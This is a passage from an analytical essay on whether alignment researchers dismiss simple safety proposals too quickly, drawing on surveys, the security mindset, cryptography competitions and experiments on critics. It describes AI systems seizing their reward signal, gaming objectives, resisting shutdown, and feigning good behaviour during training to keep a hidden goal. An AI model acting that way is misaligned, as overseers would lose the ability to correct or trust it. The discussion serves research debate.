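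The low response rate is another problem. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the questions and declined to take part because many had an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Grace replied that the field should have at least one survey on whether its researchers see existential risk as a concern.

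If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome would be about 23%, rather than the 38% observed. If they were half as likely, it would be about 55%. A factor of two seems rather large, since the invitations described the survey only vaguely and most respondents could collect $50. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. Even at 23%, serious worry would be common among people outside the safety community.

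### What safety researchers believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly compared safety researchers with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Another statement, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", is close to a simple proposal. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on it, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71.

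These are big differences, but the safety group is even smaller than it looks. All nine of its averages are multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. An average of 1.29 then means that at least six of the seven disagreed. But seven people, most of whom had been through the same programme, are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The word "always" also makes the statement easy to reject, even for someone who thinks an off switch would usually work.

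Field found that people who knew the safety literature better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing this term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

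The survey did include a small experiment on learning, in which Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between readings were not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against the idea that hearing the arguments turns people into pessimists. But only 87 people got past the reading, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from spending years in the field.

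AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed a larger sample in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part, 18% of whom were helping to lead an alignment organisation. The company recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so there is no response rate. People who avoid those forums, perhaps because they find them too gloomy, had little chance of taking part.

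Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI. In an open letter, AE Studio reported that fewer than one in ten believed current methods would do so. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Someone could say that research is off track because alignment is hard, because AGI is coming soon or because everyone is working on the wrong things. A person who believes that the field ignores simple solutions would also say it is off track, so these answers don't establish that the field is full of pessimists.

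Respondents also doubted that existing research covered the plausible approaches well. If they meant this, you would expect them to welcome neglected ideas, including simple ones. AE Studio says it is particularly interested in neglected approaches, so it had a stake in this result. In written comments, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few prominent thinkers. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so it is hard to know how common that complaint was.

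Surveyed researchers were significantly more hopeful about making major progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. A researcher who likes a simple idea may therefore keep quiet, assuming that everyone else would think it naive. This could suppress simple proposals even if pessimists are not especially common in the field.

AE Studio also gave respondents personality tests. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, or sensitivity to negative emotion, but the leaders of alignment organisations were very optimistic by temperament. So even if pessimists are more likely to enter the field, they don't seem to end up leading it.

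Respondents may also report lower probabilities than they believe. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. The commenter had also noticed themselves giving lower probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon than they usually would when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If many pessimists do this, surveys will make the field look more moderate than it is.

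The *Expert Survey* (2025), which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, has a more useful design because it asked about importance and tractability separately. Someone can think a line of research would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm and still doubt that it will succeed, and most other surveys don't separate the two clearly. However, respondents rated approaches only within the categories they had chosen as matching their expertise. This is a sensible way to get informed answers, but it also means that the people who rate an approach are largely those who chose to specialise in that area, and a simple idea that nobody specialises in may never be included in the survey.

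### Why one survey can't separate selection from learning

Suppose a survey finds that alignment researchers give the problem an average difficulty score of 80, while other AI researchers give it 50. At least three explanations would fit that result. The alignment researchers might have averaged 80 before they joined and never changed their minds. They might have averaged 50 at first and moved to 80 as they studied the problem. Or they might have started at an average of 65, which rose 10 points as they studied the problem and another 5 because their more hopeful colleagues left.

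Comparing newcomers with veterans doesn't solve this. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that AI researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Experience may make people less sympathetic, or the sympathetic ones may leave AI research early. Just as possibly, younger researchers trained after the subject had become more respectable.

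Researchers need a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, to tell these histories apart. The closest example is about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) recontacted all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey of AI researchers. They got 84 responses and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers.

Surveying new people each time can give a different result from following the same people. A fresh sample in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same as the 2058 forecast from the 2016 survey. But the 49 people who answered both times had pushed their forecast back from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this change was not statistically significant, and the fresh sample saw a slightly different definition of human-level AI. Even so, an average can stay stable while individuals change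 their minds, or shift only because new people have arrived.

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, studied something closer to the point where people enter the field. Gates used 97 interviews with AI researchers to examine whether characteristics such as demographics could predict which conversations about alignment would still have an effect months later. A follow-up like this could help identify who gets drawn in, but interest in alignment is different from a belief about how hard it is.

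A useful panel would start with people who haven't yet joined the field, such as fellowship applicants or students on an introductory course. Researchers would ask them every year how hard they expect alignment to be, including those who take other jobs. The initial difference between joiners and non-joiners would measure selection into the field. Changes in each person's answers would measure the effect of being in the field, and comparing leavers with stayers would measure selection out of it. The panel would have to keep far more of its members than the 14% whom Zhang and colleagues matched, because people who have given up on the field are the least likely to respond.

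Even a good panel couldn't show whether people who become gloomier after joining have learned something or are copying their colleagues. A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could help by choosing among them by lottery. Winners and losers would then start with similar opinions on average, so any later gap would come from taking part. If organisers also asked both groups to predict the results of particular alignment experiments, they could see whether the fellows' new opinions made their predictions more accurate. This would provide evidence on whether the pessimists are right, which selection arguments can't do.

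### From a gloomy field to an unread proposal

General pessimism doesn't determine which ideas a researcher tries, so even if a panel confirmed that pessimists are heavily over-represented, it wouldn't follow that simple proposals go unexamined.

An optimist might give a simple method a 10% chance of working and a complicated one a 5% chance. A pessimist who thinks both figures are five times too high would give them 2% and 1%, and would still rank the simple method first. If both researchers have one free month and the tests take the same amount of work, both should test the simple method.

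Testing a simple idea often takes little time, so it can be worthwhile even for a pessimist. At a 2% chance of success, a one-week test is worth running if success would be worth more than 50 weeks of work, and a real solution to alignment would be worth far more than that. Pessimism could still prevent the test if it made every option look like a waste of time, but pessimists who have decided to spend a career on alignment have already accepted low odds.

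Pessimism therefore explains the lack of scrutiny only if pessimists also believe that simple proposals are worse bets than complicated ones, or habitually reject them without comparing the two. Some pessimists do hold that belief. Someone who thinks alignment requires several separate insights will expect any one-sentence idea to supply at most one of them. The security mindset could produce the habit. Either might be common among pessimists, but counting pessimists doesn't show that it is.

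A proposal can be tested by one interested person with access to a suitable AI model, even if the average researcher doesn't approve of it. In the version of the selection model where the chance of joining doubles every 20 points, a field of 400 people would still include about 100 who think alignment is easier than the average outsider does. Selection could leave simple proposals with no testers only if it removed nearly all such people, or if those who remained had no spare time or computing power.

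A survey could fairly easily test whether pessimists are quicker than optimists to ignore simple proposals. Alignment researchers would all get the same short list of proposals, some simple and some complicated, and say whether they would ignore each one, write an objection or run a test. They would also say how hard they think alignment is. If pessimists were no quicker to ignore the simple proposals, self-selection would be a poor explanation for why they are neglected, even if most of the field turned out to be pessimistic.

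## Arguments for and against quick dismissal

Pessimists who reject a simple proposal without testing it often defend this by pointing to computer security, where designs that look sound to their inventors usually turn out to have flaws. The strength of this defence depends on whether aligning an AI is like keeping out an attacker, and on how much harm it does to reject a good idea by mistake.

### Thinking like an attacker

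In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes opening an ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to mail to the company for some. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address written on the card.

According to Schneier, engineers mostly think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. One student on a university security course collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She wondered whether anyone who knew her name could have driven the car away, though most customers would just be pleased with the quick service. Schneier says the important step is noticing the weakness. Working out whether it matters takes other knowledge, such as what the dealership's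 insurance covers.

Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* acknowledges that an obvious reaction to the ant story is "So what?" Security people worry about such oddities because an attacker may combine several into something serious, or find an unexpected use for one. For example, companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some containing bank statements.

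### How the habit reached AI safety

Yudkowsky brought this way of thinking to AI in *AI safety mindset*. One of his examples is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to reward good behaviour. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. The agent would still be working as designed, since its only goal is to maximise the signal.

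In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that it could score much higher by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted strings would look random until the key was revealed, and then compress to almost nothing.

Both proposals fit in a sentence, and in both cases the critic could describe exactly how the idea would go wrong without running an experiment. These criticisms show the security mindset at its best, and they are very different from telling someone that simple ideas never work.

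The general argument for distrusting simple proposals is that a capable AI would search through a huge number of options, including many its designers never considered, and take whichever scored best. A proposal for what to reward is therefore safe only if no unwanted option scores higher than the intended one. Yudkowsky compares this to designing a cipher rather than building a bridge. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, but a cipher has to withstand every attack the enemy can think of, so surviving ten attacks is encouraging but doesn't prove that the cipher is secure.

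Another argument is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because nobody could correct a failure afterward. In ordinary engineering, people can usually get many early designs wrong and fix them later.

The last step in Yudkowsky's argument concerns the burden of proof. Most earlier proposals were not complete solutions, and inventors are bad at finding faults in their own inventions. He concludes that everyone should presume a scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack, so critics don't have to prove that it would fail.

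Arbital's advice to people who think they have solved the whole problem openly starts from a strong prior against their idea, before any details are known. A more mundane reason it gives for impatience is that everyone in the field has already heard "a dozen terrible Total Solutions" and rarely got anything out of discussing them.

### Distrust does not rule out a test

The argument about the burden of proof is strongest when someone wants to rely on a proposal. A developer can refuse to use a one-sentence idea to align a powerful AI, even if nobody has yet shown how the idea fails. But that is no reason to refuse to examine it, and a student can still spend a week trying it on a small model.

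In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky asks inventors to attack their own schemes and then submit them to outside experts, who may be more dispassionate about the faults. Reviewers who dismiss a scheme quickly share his presumption that it is flawed but skip the sustained attack he asks for.

Security also gives no reason to prefer complicated ideas. The designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels for further scrambling. It also prevented the machine from ever encrypting a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers. Cryptographers like designs simple enough to analyse mathematically, and Yudkowsky thinks that safety schemes with many moving parts are generally less likely to work. Readers who dismiss a one-sentence proposal but admire a forty-page framework are not following this advice.

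Vague proposals are harder to refute, because the inventor can always reply that they obviously meant something else. When Hay found the flaw in AIXI, everyone could agree about it because Hutter had specified the design exactly. Arbital therefore asks for crisp ideas. It also advises newcomers to start with one part of the problem.

An anonymous commenter raised a good objection to that advice. Suppose a group thinks AI safety means preventing robots from hitting people, offending them or stealing things, and you bring them a long research agenda that you think solves the underlying problem. They suggest you start with something smaller, such as stopping robots from hitting people. Their list of parts reflects their own theory of the problem, and your idea doesn't fit it. The commenter thought some plausible approaches, including inferring people's goals from their behaviour, would look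 like attempts to solve everything at once.

The page's author agreed that it was "problematic in present form" and edited out some of the language, but asked what else one could do about people who claim to have solved alignment in fifteen seconds, some of them prestigious. The question is fair, since nobody can give every such person a full hearing, and a blunt page of advice is better than silence.

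### Is anyone attacking?

Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the comparison with security is mistaken, because researchers training an AI to have good values usually face no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in their method. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will study it. The training process will not similarly learn to defeat an alignment technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time.

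Pope also points out that neural networks keep working after changes that would break a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on separate tasks, then add together the changes in their weights to get one model good at several of the tasks. Reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, usually produces nonsense or, worse, a security hole. Someone whose instincts come from cryptography may therefore expect crude methods to fail when they would work.

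The usual reply is that training could produce a system that is an opponent, even if the training process itself isn't one. A model that had picked up the wrong goal might behave well during training to keep that goal, and so mislead its developers. Yudkowsky made much the same point in the comments on his own article. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says this possibility doesn't make today's work on values adversarial, because that work aims to avoid creating such an AI.

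The two positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky also thinks the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and that trying to outwit a hostile superintelligence would fail. They differ mainly on how often ordinary training would produce a hostile system, which the analogy with security can't settle.

The risk implied by Pope's 99% figure also depends on how many AIs are trained and whether their failures are independent. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile AI, the chance of at least one after 50 runs is about 39%. If the runs all succeed or fail together, it is still 1%. Pope is right that the technique wouldn't get worse because an attacker had adapted to it, but a 99% success rate might not be good enough if developers can't tell which runs went wrong and a single hostile AI could do irreparable damage.

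Something similar applies to a single AI that behaves well in 99% of situations. A hostile system would look for the other 1%, and so would some of its users. Pope answers that a system with good values would try to avoid those situations, much as a decent person tries to avoid being tortured into betraying their friends. That seems plausible, but it assumes that training has already given the system mostly good values.

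This suggests that the security mindset suits some simple proposals better than others. "Keep the AI in a box" and "switch it off if it misbehaves" are meant to control a system that may resist, so it makes sense to ask how the system would get round them. "Train it on good examples" is meant to produce a system that doesn't resist, so a critic should first ask what the model would learn from the examples, which is largely an empirical question.

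Pope also has a historical reason for distrusting confident experts. Classical learning theory suggested that very large neural networks would memorise their training data and then do badly on anything new. Many experienced researchers could explain why deep learning wouldn't work, and they were wrong. One case can't show how often theoretical dismissals fail, but it is a reason to be wary of expert instinct, because these researchers knew their subject well and their objections rested on more than a general suspicion of simple ideas.

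A different complaint, in an unsigned comment on *AI safety mindset*, is about priorities. The commenter agreed that existing approaches had many faults that would trouble a security expert, but was more worried about faults that would stop anyone from using them, such as making an AI a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter suggested finding some plausible approaches before becoming stricter, and guessed that this would also have been sensible in the early days of cryptography.

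### Should critics have to show the failure?

Another tradition in security gives much less weight to general objections. People who report a vulnerability often have to supply a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone could exploit it. Hackers put this more rudely as "POC or GTFO", meaning that anyone without a demonstration should go away. The LessWrong post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends something like this attitude for alignment ("wordcelism" is slang for relying too heavily on clever words).

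The post starts from the premise that people easily remember times when something changed and forget the far more numerous times when nothing did, so they give too much credit to vague predictions of change. A critic who lists twenty ways a proposal could fail may benefit in the same way. If one of them happens, the critic looks wise, and few people will remember the other nineteen. Asking for a demonstration means that adding another objection takes more work.

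Some forum users go further and want anyone who dismisses a simple proposal to write a small program in which a toy agent follows the proposal and misbehaves. This is sometimes easy. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. That result would have shown anyone who had proposed "reward it for making progress" what to fix.

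But a strict version of the rule would exclude some good objections. People saw what was wrong with AIXI without building it, and no real computer could run it exactly. A fault may also depend on abilities that current models lack, such as planning a deception over several months. If a critic builds a toy version to illustrate such a fault, the proposer can say that the toy was rigged.

Security people don't always insist on a demonstration. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed to be very secure, treat any bug that can crash it as a security flaw, even if nobody knows how to exploit it. This is reasonable because attackers have used many such bugs to break into systems. Alignment researchers have no comparable record connecting a particular kind of suspicious-looking proposal with a particular kind of disaster, so for now they have less justification for skipping the demonstration.

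A reasonable compromise is to ask critics to demonstrate a flaw when that would take little work, and otherwise to explain it in steps specific enough that the proposer can dispute one of them. For example, a critic might argue that an AI rewarded for human approval might learn to hide its mistakes, because hidden mistakes get better ratings. Saying only that a proposal "won't generalise" is not enough, because it gives the proposer no specific step to dispute.

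The broadest version of the complaint is that the pessimists' whole theory can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three are hardly neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they say that if a theory of deep learning makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, nobody can check it in time.

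They are especially annoyed by the suggestion that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives because many different goals could produce it. They reply that you could say the same about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason to suspect the colleague.

The cookie argument works well against treating good behaviour as no evidence, but less well against treating it as weak evidence. People know a lot about why colleagues bake, whereas an AI model may behave well because training adjusted it until it looked friendly.

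It is also a bit too strong to call the theory unfalsifiable, because Barnett and colleagues test part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of alien motives, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six look more like human failings. If they are right, the behaviour of existing models is evidence against the theory.

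A theory that nobody can falsify yet may still be true, and its opposite may be just as hard to check. The claim that today's methods will keep working on superhuman systems also cannot be tested until such systems exist. Asking for evidence is most useful when the dispute is about a single proposal. A critic who expects a training method to fail can say what the failure would look like and how capable a model would have to be to show it.

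### One critical try and many experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Barnett and colleagues, describe a gap between the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals and the period when it would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", they write, and those ideas must then work on the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp gap between AI that people can easily shut down and AI that could take over the world. They compare AI with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that if AI systems spend years in that middle range, developers will see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you try to enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how slowly they grow,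 because they will all turn on you once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. That is true, but the underlying worry is that a long middle period doesn't help if the important fault stays hidden until the end.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he disagreed that researchers can't learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand, and complained that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. A surgeon gets only one attempt at a particular operation, but still learns a lot from training and other patients.

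The argument that "we only get one try" is a reason not to trust an untested proposal, but it doesn't justify dismissing the proposal without testing it. If anything, having a single attempt at the end makes earlier experiments more valuable.

The value of experiments on weaker models depends on how often dangerous faults show up early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of proposals would survive the critical try, and that these always pass the experiments. If the experiments expose 60% of the bad proposals, one that passes has about a 22% chance of surviving the critical try. If they expose 95%, its chance is about 69%. If they expose none, its chance stays at 10% and the experiments are a waste of time. Barnett and colleagues seem to expect a rate near the high end, and Yudkowsky and Soares one near the low end. A 22% chance would be far too low to risk everyone's life on, but it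 would be a good reason to give the proposal more attention than its untested rivals.

### What a quick check costs

Even someone who thinks every proposal deserves a test has to decide which to test first. The invented numbers below illustrate what a quick check might save and lose.

Suppose researchers receive 1,000 proposals, of which 5 would work. Fully testing a proposal takes 200 hours and always gives the right answer. A reviewer can instead spend one hour looking for an obvious fault. This quick check passes 2% of the bad proposals and rejects 40% of the good ones.

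Testing every proposal would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of one person's working time. The quick checks take 1,000 hours and pass about 20 bad proposals and 3 good ones. Testing those 23 takes another 4,600 hours. The total is about 5,600 hours, which is 97% less, but the quick checks reject 2 of the 5 proposals that would have worked.

A second reviewer could check everything the first one rejected. If their mistakes are independent, both will reject 16% of the good proposals (40% of 40%), so the expected number of good proposals lost falls from 2 to 0.8. The total time required roughly doubles, mostly because twice as many bad proposals reach the full test. But if the second reviewer applies the same objection as the first, they will reject the same proposals, so the expected loss stays at 2 and the second reviewer's nearly 1,000 hours are wasted.

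| Method | Total hours | Working proposals found | Working proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 200,000 | 5 | 0 |
| One quick check, then test what passes | 5,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Two independent checks, then test what passes either | 10,700 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Two checks using the same objection | 6,600 | 3 | 2 |

This is a strong argument for some kind of screening, and an equally strong one against everyone screening in the same way. Ten people who have all read the same list of reasons why alignment is hard may provide little more protection than one. A second opinion from a sceptical machine-learning engineer could be more useful than nine more opinions from people on the same forum.

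Whether wrongly rejecting two of the five workable proposals matters depends on what the researchers need. If any one of the five would solve the problem, finding three is enough. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting all five is only about 1%. But if the five are variations on one idea and a single mistaken objection applies to all of them, they will probably be accepted or rejected together, and the chance of rejecting all five is 40%. The chance of rejecting every workable proposal is also 40% if there is only one.

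The check in this example is also quite good at telling good proposals from bad ones. A proposal that passes has about a 13% chance of working, compared with 0.5% for one picked at random. A stock objection that applies to every proposal would take almost no effort to use, but it would be useless because it would reject all 1,000, including the five good ones.

Each rejected proposal still has about a 1 in 490 chance of working. That is low enough to justify quick rejection as a way of deciding what to test first. It is not obviously low enough to justify never testing the rejected proposals, since testing all of them would take about 98 working years, a small effort for a solution to alignment if the first batch contained none.

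Faster tests would further weaken the case for screening. If a full test took 2 hours instead of 200, testing everything would take 2,000 hours and screening first would take about 1,050. Few people would give up two working solutions to save 950 hours. But a test that took a year or needed a frontier model would make screening unavoidable.

The 40% is probably the least certain input, because nobody knows how often alignment researchers reject ideas that would work. A confident pessimist might estimate 5%, while someone whose preferred proposal got only a brief reply might estimate 90%.

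### How cryptographers treat designs they distrust

Cryptography is the obvious example of organised distrust, since cryptographers assume that a new cipher is insecure. The best-documented recent case is a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find encryption and digital-signature methods that would resist quantum computers.

| Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|
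| Submitted by November 2017 | 82 |
| Accepted for the first round, December 2017 | 69 |
| Second round, January 2019 | 26, after some teams merged |
| Third round, July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| Chosen as standards, July 2022 | 4, with 4 others kept for further study |
| Chosen from those 4, March 2025 | 1 |

*Status Report on the First Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues) gives the early figures, NIST's report on the second round gives the third-round ones, and *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) gives the later ones. NIST initially rejected 13 submissions for not meeting its requirements, much as a forum moderator might. It then published the other 69 and invited anyone to attack them.

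People began attacking the 69 systems almost at once and had attacked 8 by the end of December 2017, according to *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020). *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) gives a fuller count. It defines a system as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to crack than AES-128, a standard cipher. By that definition, attackers broke 21 of the 69 in the first round and another 12 by November 2023, or 33 (48%) in all.

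These were mostly serious designs by people who knew the field, and nearly half of them failed within six years. This is good evidence for the pessimists' starting assumption. An alignment researcher who expects a newcomer's proposal to fail is no more cynical than a cryptographer who expects a new design to fail, and is probably more likely to be right.

However, cryptographers went beyond the assumption and produced specific attacks. Bernstein's tally counted an attack against a candidate only if it was public and applied to that particular system. Many attackers supplied a working demonstration, and the rest gave a checkable estimate of the computing resources needed. Designers could then respond, as they did with a signature system called Picnic. Attackers broke the original version in the first round, but its designers produced a new version that avoided the attack, and NIST let that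 one into the second round. If reviewers had treated the first break as proof that the whole idea was naive, there would have been no new version to examine.

Experts judged less well when they had no attack to rely on. Of the 48 systems still unbroken after the first round, NIST selected 28 to continue. Attackers later broke 10 of those 28, but only 2 of the 20 that NIST rejected. Bernstein calculates that a random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly, and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast systems that were also less secure.

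Like Bernstein, I would be careful with this result. Bernstein notes that four of the selected systems were closely related and failed together.

A simpler explanation is that attackers had far more reason to work on candidates still in the competition. Some of the 20 that NIST did not advance may look secure because nobody tried to attack them. Rejected alignment proposals may instead look hopeless because nobody tested them, so their reputation is equally poor evidence of their quality.

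The competition also shows how long a fault can stay hidden. SIKE, an encryption system, survived three rounds and more than four years of public analysis. NIST kept it for further study in July 2022, and a few weeks later researchers broke it so thoroughly that its own designers recommended against using it. A pessimist can fairly cite SIKE as a warning about methods that have passed every test so far. But continued public attack, rather than early dismissal, exposed the flaw before NIST made SIKE a standard.

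Of the 36 systems that Bernstein's count left unbroken, NIST has chosen only 5: Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon, SPHINCS+ and HQC. The other 31 weren't necessarily insecure, because NIST also considered speed, size and having several different mathematical foundations. Anyone can check the public record to see whether a system was broken or was left out for other reasons.

NIST has since repeated the exercise for additional signature systems, accepting 40 of 50 submissions in 2023 and later advancing 14 to the second round. Nine remain after another 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). The next round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026), and the teams can make technical changes during it. This is slow and expensive,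 and competitions have failures too, but Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms that people chose without a competition.

Alignment researchers couldn't copy this arrangement exactly. Cryptographers have an agreed measure of failure, and they can attack the system that people will later use. Someone testing an alignment method today has to use a weaker model than the one that matters, and may not get everyone to agree on what counts as a break. Critics can still publish a specific attack on a specific version of a proposal, and proposers can publish a repaired version for others to attack.

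## Experiments on evaluators: does difficult work earn more status?

According to the status hypothesis, researchers get more respect for the harder-looking of two equally useful ideas, so simple ideas attract fewer authors and readers. This explains why a capable researcher would avoid working on a simple proposal. A security mindset doesn't explain that, though it could make readers doubt the proposal.

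The words "equally useful" matter because difficult work is sometimes more useful, and researchers would then be right to prefer it. It also matters whether people admire the author or the idea. Proving a hard theorem shows mathematical ability, so an employer may reasonably be impressed even if the theorem doesn't help with alignment. That alone could draw ambitious people away from simple ideas. Readers make a mistake only if admiring the author leads them to think the idea is more likely to work.

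### What people in the field remember

Chris Leong, who writes about alignment, remembers a belief in the field that you had to be a genius to make progress. Leong thinks this belief has weakened with the rise of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but still leads people to overcomplicate things.

This recollection is more about ability than respect. A newcomer who thinks only geniuses make progress may drop a simple idea, assuming it must be wrong, even if nobody would think less of them for suggesting it. The recollection also supports Leong's own argument that people should try simple methods. But in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how rational agents reason and act, Leong thinks someone would probably have found any simple solutions by now.

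A mathematician who had come to think that biased reasoning lay behind their belief in AI risk wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the general public is in awe of mathematics. This fits the status hypothesis rather badly, although it is sometimes offered as evidence for it, because the writer already had respect and AI safety seemed to add "cosmic significance". The essay also suggests another explanation for complicated proposals. A field that attracts mathematicians may get mathematical ideas whether or not it admires those ideas more than simple ones.

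Testimony like this can suggest what to test, but it can't show how common a motive is. Few people will admit to choosing a research topic to look clever, so a shortage of such admissions is only weak evidence that the motive is rare.

### Harsh critics seem clever

The best-known experiment in this area is about critics, not authors. "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, tested whether negative reviewers seem more intelligent than positive ones. According to Clive Thompson's article *A Sad Fact of Life*, she took excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the name, edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version, and showed them to 55 students. The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also less warm and more cruel.

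*Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?* reproduces Amabile's abstract, which reports that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges thought the positive review had better content. This largely rules out the explanation that negative reviews are better written. The abstract also mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results, which used a different method.

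Some evidence suggests that people act on this. Thompson's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes two experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook in which people judged more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. It also describes a later study of 117 students, in which those trying to seem smart wrote more negative reviews.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht's *The cynical genius illusion* reports a similar result for cynicism, the belief that people act mainly out of self-interest. In four studies, laypeople tended to think cynics were cleverer. But in data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics generally did worse on tests of cognitive ability. These studies did not repeat Amabile's experiment, and someone can be pessimistic about alignment without being cynical about people.

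Commenters seem likely to show off in this way on a forum where well-known researchers read the comments. But they could look just as clever by attacking a complicated proposal, so Amabile's result helps explain harsh criticism in general, not a bias against simple ideas. Simple ideas may still attract more harsh criticism because they take less time to understand and dismiss than a forty-page framework.

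### Equations impress some readers

In the experiment closest to the status hypothesis, *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether people rate research more highly when it contains mathematics they can't make sense of. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read two abstracts from real papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications.

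Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation meant nothing in its new setting. On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher. This difference had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the effect was small, at about 0.22 standard deviations.

The average hides large differences between readers with different degrees. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

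| Area of degree | Readers | Points gained from the equation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
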